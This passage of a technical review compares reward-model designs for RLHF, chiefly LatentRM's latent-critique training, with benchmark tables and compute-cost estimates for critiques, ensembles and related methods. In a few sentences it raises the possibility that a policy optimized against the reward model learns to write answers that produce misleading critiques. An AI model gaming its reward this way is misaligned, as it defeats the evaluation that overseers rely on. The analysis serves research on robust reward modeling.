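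### Why fixed critiques fall short

In CLoud and Critic-RM, reward training changes the backbone that writes the critiques, so the trained model may write critiques that differ from the fixed ones its reward head learned from.

A developer could avoid this by having the model write new critiques throughout training and rewarding those whose written scores rank the responses correctly. But that reward may not reflect how useful a critique is to the head. If a critique finds a serious error in the worse response but gives both responses 7 out of 10, it earns nothing for the ranking, although the head could have used the error. Another critique might earn the full reward because its scores happen to rank the responses correctly, even though its vague remarks give the head little useful information.

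### How LatentRM scores a list of responses

LatentRM consists of two networks. One, the generator, is a language model that reads the prompt and all the candidate responses and writes a single critique of them. The critique sets out criteria, assesses each response and ends with a score from 0 to 10 for each.

The scorer starts as a copy of the generator with a reward head in place of the language-model head. It takes the prompt, the responses and the critique as input, and the reward head computes a reward from the hidden state just before each written score. The reward can therefore differ from the generator's written score for that response, though the scorer has access to the written scores of responses earlier in the list.

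For two responses, the probability of the human ranking is the Bradley-Terry probability. For longer lists, Lee and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the responses have rewards s₁, …, s_k in order of human preference, the probability of that order is

p(y|x, z) = ∏ᵢ e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + … + e^(s_k))

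where y is the ranking, x is the prompt with its responses, and z is the critique. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

### The training objective

The training data contain rankings but no critiques. As in the derivation of Critic-RM, Lee and colleagues treat the critique as an unobserved step, or latent variable. The probability of the ranking is then an average over all the critiques the generator might write:

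log p(y|x) = log E[p(y|x, z)]

Maximizing this directly is difficult because the gradient depends on which critiques are likely once the ranking is known. A further language model could learn to write such critiques, but it would add to the cost and might invent a justification for any ranking it received. Lee and colleagues maximize a lower bound instead, which follows from Jensen's inequality:

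log E[p(y|x, z)] ≥ E[log p(y|x, z)]

The right side is also a sensible goal in itself. It is the average log-probability of the correct ranking when the model writes one critique and scores the responses once. For the same average probability, it is higher when different critiques lead to similar probabilities. For example, three equally likely critiques that lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an average log-probability of −0.61, while three that all lead to 0.6 give −0.51.

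The two networks use this objective differently. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the scorer's rewards to make the human ranking more probable given the critique. Gradients can't pass from the scorer to the generator, because choosing words is a discrete step. The generator therefore trains with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The scorer provides the reward for each critique, log p(y|x, z).

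Here is one update for a pair of responses, with three critiques and invented probabilities. Each critique's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the three. The last column, 1 − p, is how strongly the loss pushes the scorer to widen the reward difference between the two responses.

| Critique | p, probability of the correct ranking | Reward, log p | Advantage for the generator | Push on the scorer |
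|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in the worse response | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.50 | 0.1 |
| Makes vague remarks about both | 0.6 | −0.51 | +0.10 | 0.4 |
| Praises the worse response | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.60 | 0.7 |

The generator becomes more likely to write the first critique and less likely to write the third. The scorer learns most from the third, which teaches it to give such praise less weight. If the written scores were correct in the first two critiques and wrong in the third, a reward for the correct order would give advantages of +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67, so it would not distinguish the useful critique from the vague one.

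In the experiments, the generator writes eight critiques per prompt. It never sees the human ranking, so it can't copy the answer into the critique. But the objective rewards a critique for helping the scorer predict the ranking, whether or not the critique is true. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found a related problem in generative reward models. Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts did not teach it to judge code reliably, and adding a reward for reasoning that agreed with human reasoning improved its accuracy. LatentRM's reward is finer than a right-or-wrong verdict, but it also depends only on the outcome.

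### Five models on one backbone

Lee and colleagues built all their models on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter language model. The training set had about 43,000 prompts with ranked responses, covering general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to expose biases. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, they removed the 40% of examples that small networks could rank most easily from surface features.

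The scalar model scores each response separately, without a critique. The generative model reads the whole list and uses the scores it writes. Lee and colleagues test it before and after reinforcement learning. The multitask hybrid has a generator and a scorer like LatentRM's, but its generator is rewarded for the accuracy of its written ranking.

That reward is Kendall's tau, which the table also uses to measure in-distribution performance. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.7 means 85% of pairs are in the right order. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

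| Model | In-distribution tau | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE Correctness | PPE, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Generative, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| Generative, trained | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| Multitask hybrid | 0.706 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 56.3 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 55.4 |

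On familiar data, the scalar model ranked responses better than the trained generative one, even though the filtering had removed many examples with easy surface cues. It was no longer ahead on RM-Bench and was only slightly ahead on PPE Correctness. Both hybrids beat the scalar model on average in all three tests.

LatentRM's advantage over the scalar model comes mostly from mathematics. Accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs rose from 71.1% to 90.9%, which accounts for about 5 of the 7 points gained in average accuracy. Chat improved by 6.6 points, code by 1.8 and safety by 0.3. The large gain in mathematics fits the notebook example of a hidden arithmetic error.

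LatentRM also relied less on style. Its accuracy was almost 20 points higher than the scalar model's on hard pairs and 3.2 points lower on easy ones. Sum-to-zero regularization also raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, but without improving the overall score.

### How much the shared objective adds

LatentRM beat the multitask hybrid by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. These margins are about 15% and 3% of LatentRM's gains over the scalar model, so the hybrid, whose generator trained on a separate reward, already achieved most of the improvement.

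Even the 1.1-point lead is uncertain. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists 129 chat, 228 code, 441 safety and 529 mathematics prompts in RM-Bench. The average weights the four domains equally, so the small chat set counts as much as the large mathematics set. Each model's average has a sampling error of about 0.7 to 1.3 points, depending on how strongly errors on different versions of a prompt are correlated. LatentRM was ahead in every domain and at every difficulty level, which makes a small real gain more plausible. But Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, and a run with another random seed could change a gap of this size.

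The training settings may also differ in the KL penalty, which Lee and colleagues specify for the baselines but not for LatentRM. If LatentRM had none, its generator was freer to change, which could account for part of LatentRM's lead.

Replacing the written scores with a scorer made a larger difference, but only on PPE Correctness. The multitask hybrid scored 7.9 points higher than the trained generative model on that benchmark and 0.4 points higher on RM-Bench, although the hybrid's generator and the generative model learn from the same kind of reward.

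The generative baseline may be unusually weak on the second test, PPE Correctness, because reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on all five parts. *CE-RM* (2026) reports that another generative model with four billion parameters did particularly well on both benchmarks compared with other generative models. The scorer might therefore add less to a better-trained baseline.

Part of LatentRM's performance comes from its backbone, which could already judge responses well. Without any reward training, this generative model beat the trained scalar model by 2.1 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on PPE Correctness. The advantage came mainly from mathematics, since it did worse on RM-Bench's chat and safety pairs. It also did much worse in-distribution, where it had not learned the annotators' preferences.

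LatentRM slightly outscored J1, a generative model built on Llama 3.3 70B that scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 70.2% on PPE Correctness. Lee and colleagues caution that such scores are not directly comparable because the models' backbones and training data differ.

### Seeing one response or the whole list

The scalar baseline reads one response at a time, while the generator and scorer in both hybrids see every response. If six of eight solutions to a problem end in the same answer, a critic can count the agreement as evidence for that answer without finding the mistake in the other two. Lee and colleagues did not test a scalar model that reads the whole list without a critique, so their results do not separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of comparing responses.

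*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. On four backbones and three datasets, it compares an ordinary scalar model with a model like GRAM, which reads both responses and picks one without reasoning first. The GRAM-like model did worse than the scalar model in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its largest gain was 0.8 points. On mathematics, it was 1.4 to 8.5 points less accurate.

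Joint reading alone therefore seems unlikely to explain LatentRM's advantage. It could still help a model that writes out a comparison. These tests were also in-distribution, whereas GRAM's original advantage was out-of-distribution.

Joint reading may also explain LatentRM's worst result. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, it scored 55.4%, compared with 64.1% for the scalar model. Feng and colleagues found that a model that reasons about one response at a time beat the scalar model on instruction following with all four backbones. The model that read both responses without reasoning scored 50.0% to 53.3%, compared with 57.0% to 63.4% for the scalar model. Although the studies use different instruction-following data, this pattern suggests that the problem lies in judging several responses together, rather than in the scorer relying on critiques that may be unreliable about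 requirements such as an exact word count.

Scalar models also did relatively well in *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether 24 reward models can adapt to different stylistic preferences. The scalar models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while generative models did much worse on writing tasks.

Because LatentRM reads the whole list, it can give the same response a different reward when the other responses change. This suits algorithms such as GRPO, which compare responses within a group, but makes rewards from separate calls harder to compare.

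### Training a policy with LatentRM

Lee and colleagues also used each reward model to train a Qwen3-4B policy for 100 steps of GRPO. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the policies' answers on about 1,000 test prompts. After a correction for length, the LatentRM policy won these shares of comparisons:

| Opponent | LatentRM policy's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 56.9 |
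| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5 |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 51.5 |
| Policy trained with the multitask hybrid | 52.0 |

The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the first two results are clearly above 50%, but the last two could be due to chance. The LatentRM policy wrote the shortest answers of any trained policy, averaging 1,289 tokens, so longer answers do not explain its wins.

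Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar policy overoptimized, because it did worse against LatentRM's policy than the original policy did. But the difference is only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The scalar reward may instead have brought no improvement, and they do not report a direct comparison of the scalar and original policies.

The LatentRM policy did worse than the multitask hybrid's policy on safety prompts and on the pairs designed to expose biases. LatentRM also had a lower tau on the in-distribution safety test (0.850) than the multitask hybrid (0.875) and the scalar model (0.929). Lee and colleagues suggest that general chat and mathematics, which make up 70% of the training data, dominated the optimization.

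The experiment does not test heavy optimization. It used a KL penalty, stopped after 100 steps, and took its test prompts from the same datasets as the reward models' training data. A longer run could show whether the policy learns to write answers that lead to misleading critiques.

One result suggests the scorer can resist some of them. When the generator's written scores ranked the responses wrongly, LatentRM's scorer corrected the ranking more often than the multitask hybrid's did. The scorer may have learned to use the evidence in a critique instead of its verdict. However, LatentRM's generator is not rewarded for accurate written scores, so those scores may poorly summarize an otherwise sound critique.

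### Other methods that train reasoning for a score

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a method for judging edited images, uses 200,000 fixed critiques written by GPT-5 instead of training critiques to improve the score directly. Its reward head and language-model head share a backbone, but the reward head does not take a critique as input. The method is therefore closer to text-generation regularization than to LatentRM.

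Feng and colleagues do train the reasoning for the score, in a method called Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), but they read the score from the language-model head. The model writes a critique of one response, then answers whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is its score. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses over possible critiques, the chosen response wins with probability

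P = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

For instance, averages of 0.8 and 0.4 give a probability of 0.67. Feng and colleagues point out that a Jensen-style lower bound does not work here. Log P contains the term −log(p⁺ + p⁻), which Jensen's inequality bounds in the wrong direction. They instead estimate the gradient from four sampled critiques per response. LatentRM avoids the problem because one critique leads directly to a probability for the whole ranking.

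BTPO was more accurate than the scalar model in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. An additional experiment with Llama 3.2 3B includes a scalar model trained on fixed critiques from the original backbone, a comparison that Lee and colleagues left out. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critique | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
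| Scalar, fixed critiques | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

The fixed critiques added at most 0.9 points, while BTPO added up to 4.4. Each dataset has about 1,000 test pairs or fewer, so only the gain in mathematics is clearly larger than the sampling error. The result suggests that a small model's critiques become much more useful when the model is trained to write critiques that improve the judgment. However, BTPO also replaces the reward head with the probability of "Yes", which may explain part of the gain.

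This is consistent with LatentRM's small lead over the multitask hybrid. Both models train their critiques, so comparing them measures only the effect of the choice of reward.

Results differ more across studies when models are rewarded for a correct verdict. The models that Feng and colleagues trained this way scored well below the scalar model and often no better than guessing, partly because they failed to follow the output format. The multitask hybrid used a similar reward successfully, so those failures may be due more to the training setup than to the reward.

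*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from making the reward depend on the final score's probabilities. Its model reasons about one response and then assigns a probability to each possible grade, and *REAL* uses the average grade under those probabilities. Suppose the correct grade is 5. If one piece of reasoning leads to probabilities of 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 4, and another leads to 0.8 and 0.2, the averages are 4.9 and 4.8. A reward for choosing the correct grade would be the same for both, but *REAL* penalizes the squared error of the average, so the first gets a higher reward. Like LatentRM, *REAL* updates both the reasoning and the prediction that follows it.

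Using *REAL* instead of the simpler reward raised the average correlation between predicted and reference grades from 0.641 to 0.679 with a 7B Mistral backbone, and from 0.632 to 0.670 with Qwen3-8B. The gains came from the three out-of-distribution test sets, while the in-distribution correlation fell slightly with both backbones.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the direct update to the prediction, the Mistral model's correlation fell only from 0.679 to 0.673, so most of the benefit came from the finer reward for reasoning. The multitask hybrid lacks this part of LatentRM's method. But *REAL* learns from absolute grades, which contain more information than a preference between two responses, so its larger gain may not carry over to preference data.

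## What does the added robustness cost?

Designs that make a scalar reward model more robust add work at different stages. A text-generation loss adds work during training, an ensemble multiplies the work of both training and scoring, and a critique requires the model to write text before every score. Which design is least demanding therefore depends on whether a developer is short of computing power, memory or time.

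### One response on one scale

Take a reward model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt and response that total 1,000 tokens, and a critique of 400 tokens. A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. (This leaves out the attention calculations, which add little for texts this short.) A plain score then takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP

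The table applies the same rule to the other designs and assumes each parameter takes two bytes. The last column multiplies the per-response figure by 51,200, the number of responses Lee and colleagues scored in each reinforcement-learning run (100 steps, 128 prompts per step and 4 responses per prompt).

| Design | Weights in memory | FLOP per score | Tokens written per score | FLOP for 51,200 scores |
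|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 16 GB | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Trained with a text-generation loss | 16 GB | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ensemble of five | 80 GB | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 0 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Critique, shared backbone | 16 GB | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 400 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Critique, separate 8B scorer | 32 GB | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 400 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The ensemble uses the most compute by this measure, because each member processes the whole text. A critique on a shared backbone, as in CLoud, adds only 40%, because the reward head can use the hidden state at the end of the critique without processing the text again. Even five critiques of the same response would take 4.8 × 10¹³ FLOP if they shared one pass over the prompt and response, much less than five models would take.

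LatentRM has a separate scorer, so two networks each process all 1,400 tokens. It can reduce this computation by processing several responses to a prompt together. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and each of four responses has 600. Scoring them in one list takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per response instead of 4.5 × 10¹³, because the networks process the prompt only once. But the generator has to write the four assessments one after another, which takes 1,600 steps, instead of writing them in parallel in 400 steps each.

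### Why the delay grows faster than the computation

A language model can read 1,000 tokens of existing text in a single pass, but writing a 400-token critique takes about 400 more passes. In each one, the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights from memory. This takes at least 8 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, which has a memory bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second, so 400 tokens take at least 3.2 seconds. The arithmetic for a score without a critique would take about 0.05 seconds at the A100's peak speed. Writing the critique first adds 40% to the FLOP count but makes the score take more than 60 times as long.

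Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, timed judgments by Qwen3-8B. A judgment based on the first output token took 0.117 seconds, and one with written reasoning took 27 seconds. After the model had read its input, the first token of reasoning took 35.5 milliseconds. At that pace, a 400-token critique would take about 14 seconds.

Batching lowers the average time per response, because one fetch of the weights can serve many critiques. This may explain why Liu and colleagues cite a much smaller gap from another study, in which a scalar model took 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples and a generative one 92.5. But batching does not produce any single critique sooner, and it uses memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, about 0.15 MB each in Qwen3-8B. For 512 critiques with their inputs, that comes to roughly 106 GB on top of the weights.

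### What this means for a reinforcement-learning run

If an A100 sustained 40% of its peak speed, scoring 51,200 responses would take about 1.8 GPU hours with the plain model and 9.1 with the ensemble. Based on FLOP counts, scoring with critiques would take 2.5 hours with a shared backbone and 5.1 with a separate scorer, but these two figures are underestimates because a GPU does less arithmetic per second when generating text.

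The delay depends mostly on how many critiques the hardware can generate at once. At 14 seconds each, generating 51,200 critiques one by one would take about 200 hours. If the hardware could generate all 512 critiques for a training step together at the same pace, they would add about 24 minutes to the whole run.

*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites earlier work that found the policy's text generation to be the most demanding part of an RLHF step, but notes that these studies did not examine the delay from scoring separately. A reward model that writes critiques also generates text, which makes the scoring delay harder to ignore.

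This rough estimate of the extra computation assumes an 8B policy and 1,000 tokens of prompt and response. Generating the response takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. A pass through the reference model for the KL penalty takes the same amount, and updating the policy takes about three times as much. These steps total 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a plain reward model brings the total to 9.6 × 10¹³. Switching from the plain reward model to a critique on a shared backbone raises that total by 7%, a separate scorer by 30%, and a five-member ensemble by 67%.

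Extra computation does not guarantee a better policy. In their RRC experiments, Wang and colleagues gave several methods the same number of queries to a 3B generative reward model. The two ranking-based methods scored about six points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than a "soft" aggregation of the model's judgments.

### What training costs

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. In the 8B example, training on a preference pair with two 1,000-token texts therefore takes 9.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training an ensemble of five takes five times as much.

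A text-generation loss requires computing output logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. In Llama 3 8B, the language-model head that computes them has about 525 million weights (4,096 entries in the hidden state times 128,256 tokens). The SFT version applies the head only to the chosen response, which adds about 3% to the computation for the pair. For a small model with a large vocabulary, such as Gemma-2B, it adds about 10%. Storing the logits for a 1,000-token response in Llama 3 8B also takes about 0.5 GB of memory at four bytes per number.

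The DPO version needs logits for both responses and a forward pass through the frozen reference model, which together add about 40% to the computation. The reference model also takes another 16 GB of memory. A developer can avoid keeping it in memory during training by calculating its log-probabilities once beforehand and storing one number per response. With LoRA, switching off the adapters recovers the original model, so a second copy is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that the SFT version took the least computation to train and was the most stable, so there is little reason to use the DPO version. Neither version adds computation or memory when the model scores a response.

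Yang and colleagues needed about 94 GPU hours on Nvidia A6000s to train a 7B model with LoRA on 40,000 pairs. At that rate, a three-member ensemble would take about 280 GPU hours, and training a single model on 400,000 pairs would take about 940. For Mistral-7B, the text-generation loss made up for the tenfold difference in data when the models were tested on RewardBench, which would save most of those 940 hours.

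Training a model to write critiques takes more computation. With 400-token critiques and one epoch per stage, CLoud's three stages take a little over three times as much computation as training a plain model, not counting the teacher. LatentRM samples eight critiques for every prompt and updates two networks on each one. For a pair of 600-token responses to a 400-token prompt, with 800 tokens of critique, this takes about 20 times as much computation as the plain model. Lee and colleagues sampled about 346,000 critiques, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

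By comparison, sum-to-zero regularization, InfoRM and HARVE add very little computation.

### Reasoning only when the model is unsure

A system can save compute by reasoning only about difficult cases. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking most candidates with a scalar model, which needs little compute, and using a generative model for those that are uncertain, important or near the top. Fast-Slow Thinking RM, released in March 2026, combines a fast and a slow judge in one Qwen3 model.

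The model reads a prompt with two responses and assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" as its first output token. If it is confident, the more probable letter is its verdict. Otherwise, the system appends the word "tie" to the input, and the model reasons at length before deciding. The slow judgment can reuse the calculations for the original input because the system adds only one token. Wu and colleagues trained the fast judgment on 20,000 preference pairs and then trained the reasoning with GRPO.

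Two measures of confidence decide when to reason:

C_I = |p(A) − p(B)|

C_T = −(1/20) Σ log p(t)

The sum runs over the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B". C_I is low when the two verdicts are almost equally likely. C_T is low when noticeable probability goes to tokens that are not verdicts at all. The model reasons only if

C_I < τ_I and C_T < τ_T

The thresholds for C_I and C_T are their averages over the training pairs that the fast judgment got right, 0.642 and 15.1 for the 8B model. If "A" has a probability of about 0.8 and "B" about 0.2, C_I is about 0.6, which is below its threshold. The model then reasons if C_T is 12, but answers "A" at once if C_T is 16.

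With the 8B backbone, this rule averaged 84.3 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 84.2 for reasoning about every pair and 77.6 for never reasoning. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning about every pair, but the saving ranged from 39.1% on RewardBench to 6.2% on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident. The average delay fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds.

The rule sent about 96% of the fast judgment's correctable errors to slow reasoning, but it also sent 61% of all cases there. A simpler rule that used only C_I saved about 41% of the tokens on average and still scored 84.1, which would make it the better choice for many uses. Neither rule can catch errors that the fast judgment makes with high confidence.

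These savings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues timed one case at a time, whereas a training step has to wait for the slowest critique in its batch, so skipping some critiques may not make the step faster. The reduction in computation can also be small. In the worked example with a shared backbone, skipping 39% of the critiques lowers the average FLOP count by only 11%, because the model still processes every response.

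The fast mode also works differently from the scalar models in the cost table. It has no reward head, and it outputs a token judgment on a pair of responses rather than a score for one. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments, while a scalar model needs eight scores. With a 400-token prompt and 600-token responses, the 28 fast judgments alone would take 5.6 times as many FLOP as the eight scores. Wu and colleagues list scoring single responses as future work.

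Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model that does no reasoning, also came close, averaging 83.2 with the same Qwen3-8B backbone. It was slightly ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench but trailed on RM-Bench, with 82.6 against 87.9. With the 4B backbone, the two models tied at 81.4. Skywork's model needs little compute per score but relies on about 20 million training annotations, a thousand times as many examples as Wu and colleagues used.

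### Training on critiques without writing them

Another way to reduce computation is to use critiques only during training. *Joint Reward Modeling*, released in February 2026, does this for a model that scores edited images. Its loss has the same form as the Generalizable Reward Model's, but the language-model head learns to write critiques of the edits instead of reproducing preferred responses. The weight on the text-generation term, α, is also much larger, at 0.7 instead of 0.01. The trained model scores an image using only the backbone and reward head, so it generates no text.

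With a Qwen3-VL-8B backbone, accuracy rose from 65.2% for the scalar-only version to 69.3% on MMRB2, a test of multimodal reward models, and from 79.2% to 85.1% on EditReward-Bench. EditReward-Bench comes from the same project as the training data, so the MMRB2 gain is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar data.

Control experiments separate the effect of critiques from that of text generation in general. Training on neutral captions of the same images raised MMRB2 accuracy to 67.1%, so a little under half of the gain did not depend on evaluative text. Training on critiques that GPT-5 wrote without access to the assigned score gave 68.2%. Shuffling the critiques, so that each one described the wrong image, lowered accuracy to 59.2%, well below the scalar-only model. The text must therefore match the example, and a text-generation loss does not help simply by keeping the language-model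 head in use.

The reward also worked better in reinforcement learning. An image-editing model trained with it improved by 1.00 on GEdit-Bench and 0.50 on ImageEdit-Bench, compared with 0.82 and 0.23 under the scalar-only reward. The result for the new reward was stable across three repetitions with different seeds, with average gains of 0.95 and 0.48.

Training the reward model took about 40 to 50 GPU hours, plus the cost of 200,000 critiques from GPT-5. Critiquing every response in four reinforcement-learning runs of 51,200 responses each would take about as many critiques, but the developer pays for the training critiques only once. The main uncertainty is whether the method works for text. Every experiment in *Joint Reward Modeling* concerns image editing, where a critique can direct attention to a visible defect. Finding a hidden arithmetic error may require intermediate steps that a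 single pass cannot perform, however well the backbone has learned from critiques.

### Gains and costs side by side

The gains in this table come from different backbones, training data and tests, so their sizes cannot be used to rank the methods. The exceptions are the text-generation loss and the three-member ensemble, whose ranges come from the same RewardBench comparisons. Gains are in percentage points over a plain scalar model unless the table names another baseline. Figures marked × are multiples of a plain model's FLOP in the worked example.

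| Method | Reported gain on unfamiliar data | Training cost | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss, SFT version (Yang and colleagues; Duan and colleagues) | 0.2 to 10.2 on RewardBench | About 1.03× | 1× |
| Ensemble of three (same studies) | 0.3 to 2.8 on RewardBench | 3× | 3× |
| Sum-to-zero regularization | 0 to 1.2 on new prompts and response models | About 1× | 1× |
| HARVE | 15 to 36 on targeted flaws, over the unedited model | About 20 example pairs per flaw | 1× |
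| Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo (Ye and colleagues) | About 12 on RewardBench for base models, −0.6 for Command R | A critique of every training response | 1.4×, plus GPT-4 Turbo |
| CLoud | 4.7 to 5.8 on RewardBench; 1.2 in a later study | About 3×, plus a teacher | 1.4×, 400 steps |
| Critic-RM | About 2.5 on three test sets | Ten critiques per response, then filtering | 1.4×, 400 steps |
| LatentRM (Lee and colleagues) | 7.1 on RM-Bench, 6.3 on PPE Correctness | About 20× | 2.8×, at least 400 steps |
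| Fast-Slow Thinking RM (Wu and colleagues) | 6.7 over its own fast mode, averaged over three tests | 20,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning | 22.5% fewer tokens than constant reasoning; judges pairs |
| *Joint Reward Modeling* (images only) | 4.1 on MMRB2 | 200,000 GPT-5 critiques and 40 to 50 GPU hours | 1× |
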